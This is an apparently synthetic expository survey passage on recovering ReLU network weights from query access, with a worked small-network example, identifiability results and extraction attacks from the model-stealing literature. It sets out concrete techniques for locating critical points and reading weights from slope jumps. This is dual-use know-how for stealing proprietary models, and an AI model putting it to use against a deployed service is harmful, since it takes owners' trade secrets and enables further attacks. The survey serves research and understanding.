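# Recovering Neural Network Weights from Queries, and Why the Inputs Must Be Diverse

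## What it means to recover a network's weights from its outputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases, that are set during training. Companies often let people send inputs, such as photographs, to a network and get answers back without seeing these numbers. Weight recovery means trying to work out the numbers from the answers alone. Much of the recent work comes from cryptographers, who call it cryptanalytic extraction and call the hidden network the oracle. Attackers choose the inputs, and their choice affects what they can learn. A network has layers of small units called neurons, which switch on for some inputs and off for others. The weight that links a neuron to one in the next layer affects the output only while the first neuron is on, so an attacker whose inputs never switch that neuron on learns nothing about the weight.

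*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) gives two reasons why owners keep weights secret. A trained network is an expensive trade secret, and anyone who holds the weights can more easily craft inputs that fool it or extract private training data from it. Attackers want the weights either to take the network itself or to make these further attacks easier, motives that *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls theft and reconnaissance.

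### A network small enough to work by hand

Most of the research concerns fully connected ReLU networks, which pass their input through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and adds another number, its bias. The total is the neuron's pre-activation, t. The neuron then applies the activation function ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, t), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns all others into zero. A neuron is active on an input if its pre-activation is positive, and inactive otherwise. The final layer also computes weighted sums but doesn't apply ReLU.

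Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, give an example in an appendix with two inputs, three neurons in the first layer, two in the second and a single output. With inputs x and y, the first-layer pre-activations are

- neuron 1: x + y + 1
- neuron 2: x − y − 2
- neuron 3: 0.5x + 2y − 5

Write h1, h2 and h3 for what these neurons pass on after the ReLU. The two neurons of the second layer have the pre-activations

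- u = 2h1 − 4h2 − h3 − 2
- v = −3h1 + 4h2 + 5h3 − 3

and the output is ReLU(u) − ReLU(v) + 3.

At the input (2, 2) the first-layer pre-activations are 5, −2 and 0. So h1 is 5, the other two are zero, u is 8, v is −18, and the output is 11. Neuron 3 sits exactly at its switching point. On the side where it stays inactive, u works out to 2x + 2y and the output to 2x + 2y + 3. On the other side u also loses 0.5x + 2y − 5, and the output becomes 1.5x + 8. Both formulas give 11 at (2, 2), as they must, because the network is continuous. But the slope, meaning the pair of rates at which the output changes with x and with y, jumps from (2, 2) to (1.5, 0). The jump is (−0.5, −2), which is neuron 3's own pair of weights times −1, and this is the leak that recovery methods exploit. (The appendix prints a slope of (2.5, 4) at this point, which does not follow from its own matrices. It is what comes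 out if one drops the minus sign on the weight from neuron 3 to u.)

The same thing happens in a network of any size. Once we fix which neurons are active, each ReLU either passes its pre-activation through or outputs zero, and the network reduces to a chain of matrix multiplications. In a three-layer network with weight matrices A1, A2 and A3, the slope is A3·D2·A2·D1·A1, where D1 and D2 are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The slope stays constant as long as D1 and D2 do. The set of neurons active on an input is its activation pattern. A connected set of inputs that share a pattern is a linear region, and on it the network is affine, meaning that its output is a fixed slope times the input plus a constant.

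The example has 18 linear regions, but only 12 pieces can be distinguished from the outputs. In seven of the 18 regions, u and v are both inactive and the output is exactly 3, so those seven merge into one flat plateau. The plateau also hides part of neuron 1's switching line, x + y = −1. The line crosses the plateau from about x = −5.07 to x = 0.875, and no query near that stretch would reveal the switch.

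The theorems in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) assume that there is no merging of this kind, where a neuron's switch does not show in the output. The paper notes that such merging can happen when an entire layer goes to zero. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that, for all but exceptional parameter settings, it happens exactly where all the neurons of some layer are inactive.

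### Flat surfaces and bent ones

A critical point of a neuron is an input at which the neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero, and a neuron's critical points together form its critical surface. In the first layer, the pre-activation is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the surface is flat. With two inputs it is a straight line, and with the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph it is a 3,071-dimensional hyperplane.

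The surfaces of deeper neurons bend because these neurons receive the outputs of other ReLUs. The surface of u, for instance, has four straight pieces because it crosses four regions, each with a different combination of active first-layer neurons and therefore a different formula for u.

| Active first-layer neurons | Formula for u | Stretch on which u = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1.5x + 5 | straight up from (−10/3, 10/3) |
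| 1 | 2x + 2y | (−10/3, 10/3) to (1, −1) |
| 1 and 2 | −2x + 6y + 8 | (1, −1) to (46/7, 6/7) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −2.5x + 4y + 13 | from (46/7, 6/7) off to the upper right |

The corner at (1, −1) lies on neuron 2's line and the other two lie on neuron 3's. Rolnick and Körding prove the general rule that, outside a negligible set of networks and given their assumption about regions, a neuron's surface bends exactly where it crosses the surface of a neuron in an earlier layer. So where two surfaces cross and one of them bends, the bent one belongs to the deeper neuron, which lets us infer the order of the layers from the geometry.

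The amount of bending also gives information about the weights. When u's surface crosses neuron 2's line, its slope changes from (2, 2) to (−2, 6). The difference is (−4, 4), which is −4 times neuron 2's weights (1, −1), and −4 is the weight that connects neuron 2 to u.

Neuron 1's line is missing from the table because u's surface never crosses it. Whenever neuron 1 is inactive, u is at most −2, so neuron 1 is active at every critical point of u. By contrast, v's surface has five stretches and crosses the lines of all three first-layer neurons. Which sides of the earlier neurons a deeper surface reaches depends on the network, and an attacker cannot change this.

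### What no query can settle

Networks with different weights can compute the same function. Reordering neurons 1, 2 and 3 doesn't change the function if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. The function also stays the same if we double neuron 1's incoming weights and bias, so that its pre-activation becomes 2x + 2y + 2, and halve its outgoing weights from 2 and −3 to 1 and −1.5, because max(0, ct) equals c·max(0, t) for every positive c. Jagielski and colleagues therefore conclude that an attacker cannot recover a ReLU network's exact weights from inputs and outputs, and can at best find the family of indistinguishable networks that the target belongs to.

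Any member of the family serves the attacker equally well, since they all compute the same function. The example has 20 weights and biases, and each of its five hidden neurons has one scale that can be chosen freely. That leaves 15 numbers that the function can determine. This count matches a formula that Grillo and Montúfar prove for every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer.

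Multiplying neuron 3's weights and bias by a negative factor, such as −1, leaves its critical line in place but makes the neuron active on the wrong side. With everything else unchanged, the output is 13 instead of 11 at (2, 3), and 7 instead of 9 at (2, 1). Because max(0, t) = t + max(0, −t), the flipped neuron with its old outgoing weights still produces the right kink in the right place, and the output is missing only a linear term.

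Usually nothing in the network can supply that term, but sometimes other neurons in the same layer can, if they stay active on every input they receive. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) works out when this is possible for a single hidden layer with non-negative inputs. Every layer after the first receives inputs of this kind. The analysis assumes that the parameters are not exceptional and that no neuron is superfluous. If the layer has fewer always-active neurons than inputs and fewer than outputs, only the original signs reproduce the function. If it has as many always-active neurons as inputs, and at least that many outputs, every combination of signs can work with suitable adjustments. So a wrong sign usually, but not always, changes the function.

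Attacks therefore have two steps. The first uses measurements at critical points to recover a neuron's incoming weights up to an unknown nonzero factor. The weights in this form are called the neuron's signature. The size of the factor does not matter because, as *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) explains, the attacker can compensate by dividing the corresponding weights of the next layer by the same amount. The second step, sign recovery, finds the factor's sign by determining on which side of the critical surface the neuron is active.

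Reordering and positive rescaling are not always the only changes to the weights that preserve a network's function. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes four further mechanisms by which different weights can compute the same function. Grillo and Montúfar show that each architecture covered by their theorem has an open set of parameter settings (one that contains all the near neighbours of each setting in it) where only reordering and rescaling preserve the function. But they also construct open sets where other changes preserve it too, even though no neuron can be removed without changing the function, so such cases are not rare. If the target is in one of these latter sets, an attacker may still recover a network that behaves identically, but cannot know whether its weights match.

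### How close is close enough

Computers round numbers, so even a successful attack ends with small errors. Carlini and colleagues therefore measure success with two numbers. Networks f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if, for an input x drawn at random from S,

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

In words, the outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs. For example, on the square of side 1 centred on (2, 2), the copy with neuron 3 flipped differs from the original by |0.5x + 2y − 5|. This error reaches 1.25 at two corners and is at most 0.5 on exactly half the square. The copy is therefore both (1.25, 0)- and (0.5, 0.5)-functionally equivalent to the original on that square.

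Neither pair is very informative without S, the set of inputs, and published results use different sets. Carlini and colleagues use inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1, while Liu and colleagues use coordinates between −1,000 and 1,000. Liu and colleagues also divide the error by the size of the true output, which makes their ε a relative error. The ε values in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

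Functional equivalence is a much stricter requirement than those usually placed on a copied model. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish it from two weaker goals, fidelity and task accuracy. Fidelity is agreement with the target's predictions, including its mistakes, on some distribution of inputs. Task accuracy is how often the copy's predictions are correct, whether or not they match the target's. Researchers usually pursue either goal by training a second network, the student, on the target's outputs. A student can do very well by these standards while its weights look nothing like the target's.

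A network trained to copy another can match it well on ordinary inputs and badly elsewhere. Jagielski and colleagues trained students on labels from an oracle, the network being copied, for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Even students that started from the oracle's own initial weights and received the data in the same order agreed with it on only 93.7% of test pictures and 65.7% of inputs drawn uniformly at random. Matching predictions also don't imply matching weights, as *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) notes about its own reconstructions of two image classifiers, which matched the originals' predictions 56.40% and 58.29% of the time.

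No attack can efficiently guarantee functional equivalence for every ReLU network. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks with 3k neurons per layer whose output is zero except in a small region of the input space. If each input can take p values, finding that region takes on the order of p^k queries. For 8-bit pixels (p = 256) and 30 neurons per layer, that is about 2^80 queries. They also show that checking whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce networks like these, and any efficient attack has to assume that its target is not one of them.

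### What the attacker may send and see

The standard setting grants the attacker quite a lot. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker

- knows the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the number of neurons in each;
- may submit any real-valued input at all;
- receives the network's complete numerical output, with no rounding or other processing;
- faces a network that uses ReLU throughout and computes in 64-bit arithmetic.

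They also assume, for convenience, that the network outputs a single number. They consider only the ReLU assumption fundamental, because the method needs a function made of linear pieces. In 2025, Liu and colleagues kept all of these assumptions except the single output.

One of these assumptions, that the attacker knows the architecture, has turned out to be unnecessary. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work had already shown how to recover the layer sizes of fully connected networks. Its own method does the same for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and recovered the architecture exactly in every model tested. The assumption that the attacker can choose any input is harder to defend, because a service that accepts only valid image files would reject most inputs in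 a box 1,000 units deep. The 64-bit arithmetic matters because the attacker estimates slopes from tiny differences between outputs, which coarse rounding would hide.

Then there is the question of what comes back. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, list five levels of access, here from least to most informative:

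1. the most likely label only, known as the hard label;
2. that label with its probability;
3. the few most likely labels with their probabilities;
4. all labels with their probabilities;
5. the raw outputs, before the network turns them into probabilities.

Cryptanalytic work concentrates on the two ends of this list. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the other standard assumptions and still aims for functional equivalence with δ = 0, but gives the attacker only labels, which carry far less information. Suppose a service reported only whether the example network's output exceeds 10. Near (2, 2), the output is about 11 on both sides of neuron 3's line, so the service would answer "yes" on both sides, and the attacker could not tell that the slope had changed.

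## Proofs that outputs determine weights, 1994 to 2023

Mathematicians asked whether a network's outputs determine its weights long before anyone tried to use those outputs to copy a network. Hecht-Nielsen posed the question in 1990, and others soon settled it for networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of neurons between input and output. Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, settled it for any number of layers.

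Fefferman's networks use tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that climbs from −1 to 1, where later networks use ReLU. Because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), we can flip the signs of a neuron's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights without changing the function. Apart from these flips and the order of the neurons, Fefferman proved that the outputs on all inputs determine everything, including the number of layers and their sizes. The proof assumes that

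- all weights and biases are non-zero;
- no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value;
- the ratio of the weights from one neuron to any two neurons in the next layer is not a fraction with a small denominator (the bound is 100 times a layer's width).

Almost all networks meet these conditions.

In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel sketch the proof for a network with a single input t, which can be complex. The function tanh(t/2) becomes infinite at the odd multiples of πi. A first-layer neuron with weight w and bias θ therefore becomes infinite at the evenly spaced points ((2m+1)πi − θ)/w, one for each integer m. If w is 2 and θ is 1, these points all have real part −0.5 and lie π apart. The spacing gives the size of w and the real part then gives θ, up to a common sign. Near each of these points the neuron's output takes arbitrarily large values,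 so a second-layer neuron that receives it becomes infinite at infinitely many points that accumulate there. The third layer's infinities accumulate at the second layer's in the same way. We can therefore separate the layers by repeatedly keeping only the points where infinities accumulate. The number of rounds gives the depth, and the last points left give the first layer. The condition on ratios is needed because the odd integers and the even integers together form a single evenly spaced sequence, so the infinities of two neurons could be mistaken for those of one.

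None of this gives an attacker a usable method. The infinities lie at complex inputs, and finding them would require extending the function there from perfect knowledge of its values at real inputs. A finite list of rounded outputs fits many functions with different infinities. Networks with similar outputs also need not have similar weights. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2021) cites a proof that some sequences of networks have outputs that shrink to zero everywhere while their weights grow without limit, even if each network's weights are replaced by others that compute the same function. Such sequences exist for every activation function in practical use, as long as the first hidden layer has at least three neurons.

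### Why ReLU networks are harder

The outputs of a tanh network on any small range of inputs determine its outputs everywhere. But a ReLU network's outputs on one linear region don't show where any neuron switches on or off. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give two examples with a single input x.

The first is max(0, x + a) − a, where a is any positive number. If we can only send inputs of 1 or more, the neuron is always active, so the output is x for every a. One query below −a would return −a and reveal a.

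The second example adds a neuron after the first: max(0, max(0, x + a) − 1 − a). For every input and every positive a, this equals max(0, x − 1). The first neuron switches on at x = −a, but the second is inactive until x reaches 1, so the switch doesn't affect the output. An attacker therefore can't recover a from any range of inputs, unlike in the first example, where a wider range is enough.

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, deal with hidden switches by studying networks they call transparent, in which every input leaves at least one neuron active in each layer. For almost all transparent networks, the slope changes exactly on the neurons' critical surfaces. Bends in these surfaces show which layer each belongs to, but only if the surfaces cross often enough. Otherwise, a flat surface from the second layer can look just like one from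 the first.

Phuong and Lampert therefore construct a network in which each first-layer surface starts a chain. Some second-layer surface bends at it, some third-layer surface bends at that one, and so on up to the last hidden layer. Only a first-layer surface can start a chain that long. Once the first layer is known, the same argument applies to the rest of the network. They conclude that every architecture with one output and hidden layers of at least two neurons, none wider than the layer before, has at least one network whose function fixes its weights up to order and scale. An attacker can't tell from this result whether a particular target is such a network.

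Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give conditions that one can check for a particular network and a particular set of inputs, the domain. For every hidden layer:

1. No neuron's weights are a linear combination of the other neurons' weights, so the layer cannot be wider than the one before.
2. Every neuron switches somewhere inside the set of values that the domain sends to its layer.
3. Wherever a neuron switches, a change in its output changes the network's output.
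4. The surfaces of later layers never join up into a complete flat hyperplane across the domain, so any complete hyperplane must belong to the layer under study.

If two networks of the same architecture both meet these conditions and agree on the domain, their weights agree up to order and scale. The second condition excludes the first of the two examples, and the third excludes the other. The paper shows why the fourth is needed by comparing −max(0, 1 − max(0, x)) with max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)) − 1. Both networks compute the same function, with kinks at 0 and 1, but the first layer makes the kink at 0 in the first network and the kink at 1 in the second.

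Rolnick and Körding require the surfaces of every two connected neurons to cross, while Bona-Pellissier and colleagues only need each deeper surface to cross one earlier surface. But Rolnick and Körding let layers widen, which Bona-Pellissier and colleagues do not. The small network from earlier fails both sets of conditions, because its first layer is wider than its input and the surface of u never crosses neuron 1's line.

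### Hidden symmetries

In *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick took up the opposite case from Phuong and Lampert, architectures in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input. They proved that a set of parameter settings with positive volume has no symmetries besides reordering and rescaling. They then described how further symmetries arise elsewhere:

- A neuron may never be active, in which case small changes to its weights do nothing.
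- Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be active together. The weight between them then has no effect, because either the first neuron passes on zero or the second one does.
- A later ReLU may flatten the only part of the input space where some earlier weights made a difference.
- The values that activate a neuron may all lie in a flat slice of the space of possible values. The neuron's hyperplane can then pivot about its intersection with that slice without changing the function.

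The second case matters most for choosing inputs. The weight between the two neurons cannot be recovered even if both visibly switch.

To estimate how common such symmetries are, they generated 5,000 random, untrained networks for each of several architectures. For each network, they counted the independent ways in which small changes to the weights could alter the outputs on a large random set of inputs. If the count reaches its theoretical maximum, no continuous change to the weights except rescaling preserves the function. With 5, 10 or 15 neurons in the input and each hidden layer, the count reached its maximum in 25%, 48% and 66% of networks with three hidden layers, but in only 1%, 3% and 5% of networks with five. The true shares may be higher, since a weight that affects the outputs only in a small region appears to have no effect if no random input lands there. The researchers report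 that their conclusions did not depend on the number of inputs, so the decline with depth is probably real, at least in untrained networks.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct deep networks in which every pair of consecutive layers has identifiable weights but the whole network does not, so checking a network piece by piece is not enough to show that its weights are identifiable. According to *Flat oceans* (2026), researchers have fully described which weights give the same function for tanh-type networks, ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a class of three-layer ReLU networks.

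### Algorithms with guarantees

An algorithm that recovers weights has to find the revealing inputs that a uniqueness theorem can assume exist. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) gives a method for networks with one hidden layer that needs on the order of d·h·log(h/p) queries, where d is the number of inputs, h the number of neurons and p the permitted chance of failure. The method assumes that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, so the layer can't have more neurons than inputs.

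Chen, Klivans and Meka, in *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks From Queries* (2021), drop that assumption. They start with a random line through the input space, which almost surely crosses each neuron's hyperplane exactly once. The obvious next step is a binary search, in which one compares slopes at the ends and the middle of the line and keeps a half where they differ. But consider three neurons that add up to

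max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − w) − max(0, 2x − 2a − w).

This function is zero everywhere except for a small bump between a and a + w. The slope is zero at both ends of the search interval and usually in the middle, so the slopes don't indicate which half contains the bump.

Chen and colleagues instead cut the line into short, equal intervals and measure the slope at the middle of each one. The difference between the slopes on either side of a switch gives that neuron's weights up to sign, so they take the slope differences between all pairs of intervals as candidate neurons. They prove that switches on a random line are too close together to separate only when the neurons are nearly alike, and that a cluster of such neurons can be replaced with at most two neurons or a linear function. They then use linear regression on further random queries to combine the candidates. The number of queries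 is polynomial in the number of inputs and neurons, the size of the weights and biases, and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted mean squared error on normally distributed inputs. The resulting network closely approximates the target function, but its weights need not match the target's.

No one had found a polynomial-time algorithm for the same task from random examples, where the learner sees outputs but doesn't choose the inputs. Chen and colleagues point to lower bounds which suggest that none exists, although these apply only to restricted kinds of algorithm or rest on unproved hardness assumptions. Each output is a sum over an unknown set of active neurons, and with scattered examples the learner must work out all these sets at once. A learner who chooses the inputs can place them close together on both sides of the point where one neuron turns on or off, then subtract the slopes to cancel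 all the other neurons. Even with queries, finding a bump of width w takes on the order of 1/w of them.

*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives an algorithm that recovers the network's function exactly from exact outputs. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of d1 neurons, it needs on the order of d1·(d + log(1/r)) queries, where r is small if the network is nearly degenerate, for example because the surfaces where two neurons switch on or off almost coincide. For two hidden layers, the number of queries is polynomial in d, log(1/r) and the widths of both layers, but the first layer must have at most d neurons, and changing any of its outputs, from any non-negative starting values, must change the final output.

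The second condition ensures that the search finds every first-layer neuron. Outside degenerate cases, each first-layer hyperplane crosses a given coordinate axis exactly once, and the condition makes the neuron's switch visible there. A search along a single axis therefore finds all of these hyperplanes, along with pieces of second-layer surfaces. To tell them apart, the algorithm extends each piece as a flat plane and tests points on it that lie beyond each of the other planes it has found. If the slope no longer changes at one of these points, the surface must have bent, so it belongs to the second layer.

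To find a first-layer neuron's sign, the algorithm moves off the neuron's surface in a direction that leaves the other first-layer pre-activations unchanged. The output changes only on the active side. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can choose inputs that produce any non-negative values at the second layer, which reduces the problem to one hidden layer with non-negative inputs. A neuron that switches on such inputs must switch on at least one of the positive coordinate axes, so searching along each axis finds all such neurons. The algorithm doesn't need the second layer's signs, because it corrects for wrong ones with an added linear term.

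Querying a network at nearby inputs gives estimates of its second derivatives if its activation functions are smooth. In *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Fornasier, Klock and Rauchensteiner (2019) use these estimates to extract the weights of two hidden layers with a polynomial number of samples. The step that assigns weights to layers is partly heuristic.

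Jayaram, Woodruff and Zhang (2020), in *Span Recovery for Deep Neural Networks with Applications to Input Obfuscation*, handle networks with many layers by trying to recover only the span of the first layer's k weight vectors, which is the set of input directions that can affect the output. The slope at any input is a combination of the weight vectors of the active first-layer neurons, so it lies in this span. Their algorithm measures slopes at random inputs and provably recovers at least k/2 of the k dimensions, using on the order of k·n·log k queries for a network with n inputs. It can choose all the queries in advance. To measure each slope, it also queries close neighbours of the random input, which ordinary random examples don't include.

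The guarantee requires diverse activation patterns. Jayaram and colleagues assume that random inputs produce each of the 2^k possible patterns of a first layer with k neurons with a probability not far below 1/2^k. While the slopes found so far span fewer than k/2 dimensions, only a small share of these patterns produce a slope within that span, so a new input will probably add a dimension. In experiments on a network with layers of 80, 40, 30, 20 and 10 neurons, they recovered the full span of the first layer from fewer than 100 random inputs, though they computed the slopes directly instead of estimating them from queries. They sometimes recovered only part of the span when later layers had fewer than ten neurons.

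Jayaram and colleagues also assume that every first-layer neuron affects the output whenever each later layer has at least one active neuron. This is close to Phuong and Lampert's transparency, to the third condition of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, and to Daniely and Granot's requirement that every change reaches the output. Each of these conditions ensures that a neuron's switching is visible in the output for some inputs. Chen and colleagues need no such assumption because their networks have only one hidden layer, so no later hidden layer can block the effect of a switch.

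In deeper networks, whether a first-layer switch is visible depends on the target network. Daniely and Granot prove that their condition holds for most networks whose second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first, but the 80-neuron layer in the span experiments feeds into a layer half its size. In a network that narrows like this, a first-layer switch may be visible on only some of the lines that cross its surface, so an attacker may have to search along several.

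## Reading weights where a neuron switches, 2016 to 2020

The simplest models to recover have no neurons that switch on and off. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked logistic regression, which computes a single weighted sum w·x + b and converts it into a probability p. Because ln(p/(1 − p)) equals w·x + b, each answer gives the attacker one linear equation. A model with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 queries are enough to recover them all. Across the models they trained, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. They estimated the attack would cost less than $0.10 on Google's prediction service.

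Tramèr and colleagues also tried networks with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. The equations for these networks aren't linear, so the researchers trained a copy to fit the target's answers, though training can settle on a copy that doesn't match the target. For a target with 2,225 unknown numbers, 1,112 queries gave a copy that chose the same label as the target on 94.32% of random inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.99%. An attacker could use such a copy, but its weights need not resemble the target's. To recover the weights themselves, an attacker needs equations in which one neuron's weights appear alone, and can get them from critical points.

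### The jump in slope

Take a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b, and suppose that no other neuron switches near one of its critical points. Close to that point, the output is

f(x) = g·max(0, w·x + b) + c·x + e.

Here g is the rate at which the network's output changes with this neuron's output. The term c·x + e is the contribution of everything else, which is affine because no other neuron switches. The slope is c on the neuron's inactive side and c + g·w on its active side. Subtracting the first slope from the second leaves g·w, a multiple of the neuron's weights.

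In a network with one hidden layer, g is the neuron's outgoing weight. In a deeper network, each path from the neuron to the output through active neurons contributes the product of the weights along it, and g is the sum of these products. In the example network, neuron 3 switches at (2, 2), where u is active and v isn't, so the only path goes through u. The weights on that path are −1 and 1, so g is −1. The jump there, (−0.5, −2), is therefore −1 times neuron 3's own weights.

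At (14, −1), farther along neuron 3's line, v is active and u isn't. The path through v has weights 5 and −1, so g is −5. The slope goes from (−1, 7) to (−3.5, −3), a jump of (−2.5, −10). The attacker doesn't know g at either point, but the entries of both jumps are in the ratio 1 to 4, so both give the signature (1, 4). The pre-activation is zero at (2, 2), so 1·2 + 4·2 + b = 0 and the bias b is −10. The result, (1, 4, −10), is twice neuron 3's true weights and bias, (0.5, 2, −5). The jump would be the same if neuron 3 were active on the other side of its line, so the sign is still unknown.

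In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues used this jump to recover networks with one hidden layer. They considered a service that explains each prediction by returning the slope, which indicates how strongly each input affects the output, so one answer contains d numbers for a network with d inputs. They proved that on the order of h·log h queries are enough to recover a network with h hidden neurons, however many inputs it has. An attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of d·h queries. The survey *SoK* (2026) repeats this comparison.

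Milli and colleagues assumed that the network has no biases, which makes the signs easy to find because every neuron that is active at an input x is then inactive at −x. They wrote the network as a sum in which each recovered vector appears once with each sign, each time with its own unknown coefficient. They then queried h inputs from a single linear region, along with their negatives, and solved the resulting 2h linear equations for the coefficients. With the first h inputs alone, half of the coefficients would not appear in any equation, because the terms they multiply are zero throughout the region. The method therefore already depends on inputs from both sides of every neuron, which the attacker gets by negating the first h inputs.

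They also used slopes to train a copy of a small image classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries when trained on both slopes and outputs, but needed 1,000 when trained on outputs alone.

### Slopes from outputs alone

Few services return slopes, but Jagielski and colleagues showed that an attacker can estimate them from ordinary outputs precisely enough to recover a layer. At (1.9, 2), (2, 2) and (2.1, 2), the example network's outputs are 10.8, 11 and 11.15. The slope in the x direction is therefore 0.2/0.1 = 2 on the left and 0.15/0.1 = 1.5 on the right, a difference of −0.5. The same measurement in the y direction gives slopes of 2 and 0, a difference of −2. The ratio of the two differences is again 1 to 4.

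Each measurement crosses the neuron's surface along the direction being tested, and the sign of the weight in that direction determines whether it meets the active or inactive side first. The measurement therefore gives only the weight's size relative to the others. To compare the signs of two weights, the attacker also measures along the diagonal. For neuron 3, the diagonal difference is −2.5, the sum of −0.5 and −2, so the two weights have the same sign. Neuron 2 has weights (1, −1). At (4, 2), which is on its line, the differences are −4 along x, −4 along y and 0 along the diagonal. The two contributions cancel along the diagonal, so the weights have opposite signs.

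This determines the signs in the signature, except that all of them might still need to be flipped together. To find out whether they do, Jagielski and colleagues move the input in a direction that changes only one neuron's pre-activation, which is essentially the same test that Daniely and Granot's later algorithm uses. Such directions exist when the layer has fewer neurons than inputs and no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others'. The method fails on the example network, which has three first-layer neurons and two inputs, because holding the pre-activations of neurons 1 and 2 fixed also fixes x and y. Once the first layer is recovered, recovering the output layer is an ordinary linear problem.

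They tested the attack on networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST. With up to 50,000 parameters, the extracted network chose the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images, and with 100,000 parameters the networks disagreed on two. The attack used about 12 queries per parameter. On average the first-layer weights were correct to 23 binary digits, an error of roughly 0.0000009. Batina and colleagues had earlier recovered the weights of a similar-sized network to within 0.0025 by measuring a chip's electromagnetic emissions, which requires physical access to the machine.

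About one slope estimate in 10,000 went badly wrong, though. One wrong weight does limited damage, but the attacker computes the bias from the weights, and a wrong bias affects the neuron on every input. Jagielski and colleagues repaired much of this damage by keeping the extracted first-layer weights and training a correction to the biases along with the output layer. At 400,000 parameters, the repaired network still agreed with the original on 99.31% of the test images.

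### Searching along a line

All of these measurements start from a critical point, which the attacker must first find. The output along a random line usually has a kink where the line crosses a first-layer hyperplane. In the example network, the line y = 2 gives the following outputs.

| x | Output | Neuron that switches at the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| below −2 | 3 | u |
| −2 to 2 | 2x + 7 | neuron 3 |
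| 2 to 4 | 1.5x + 8 | neuron 2 |
| 4 to 8.4 | 24 − 2.5x | u |
| 8.4 to about 9.43 | 3 | v |
| above 9.43 | 36 − 3.5x | none |

Neuron 1 switches at x = −3, but this is on the plateau, so the line doesn't reveal it.

Milli and colleagues found kinks by binary search. The search can fail if two kinks are closer together than its resolution or if one lies beyond the ends of the line, and they bounded both risks. If the line starts at a random point and extends l times a random vector in each direction, the chance that a given neuron switches beyond its ends is at most 2/(πl). They set l to h², so with h = 32 neurons, the chance that any neuron switches beyond the ends is at most about 2%.

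Each halving adds only one binary digit of precision. Jagielski and colleagues replaced most of these steps with a calculation that relies on the output being made of straight pieces. Suppose the attacker measures the output and slope at x = 0 and x = 3 on the line above. At 0 the output is 7 and the slope is 2, so the left piece is 7 + 2x. At 3 the output is 12.5 and the slope is 1.5, so the right piece is 8 + 1.5x. The two lines meet at x = 2, where both give 11. The attacker then queries x = 2. If the output is 11, as it is here, there is almost certainly only one kink between 0 and 3, and the attacker knows its location to high precision. This takes five queries, two for each end and one for the check.

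Between x = 0 and x = 6, the same calculation puts the kink at about 3.78 and predicts an output of 14.56 there. The true output is 13.67, so the interval must contain more than one kink. The attacker splits the interval at 3, repeats the calculation on each half, and correctly finds kinks at 2 and 4.

The check can pass by coincidence when there are several kinks, but Carlini and colleagues report that this doesn't happen in practice. Their search also skips an interval if the slopes at its ends are equal, which is riskier. In the example, the slope is zero at both x = −2.5 and x = 9, so a search that started from this interval would miss all four kinks inside it. Rolnick and Körding compare average slopes over neighbouring stretches instead. With the midpoint at 3.25, the three outputs are 3, 12.875 and 3, so the two average slopes differ and the interval must contain a kink. They also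 place their lines far from the origin, where the surfaces of different neurons are less crowded and easier to separate.

### Separating the layers

Every kink comes from the same layer when a network has only one hidden layer, but a deeper network mixes kinks from all its hidden layers. On the example line, only two of the five visible kinks come from first-layer neurons. Jagielski and colleagues saw this mixing as one of three obstacles to extending their attack to deeper networks. The other two are that an attacker can't freely choose the inputs to a deeper neuron, and that small errors in one layer cause larger errors in the next.

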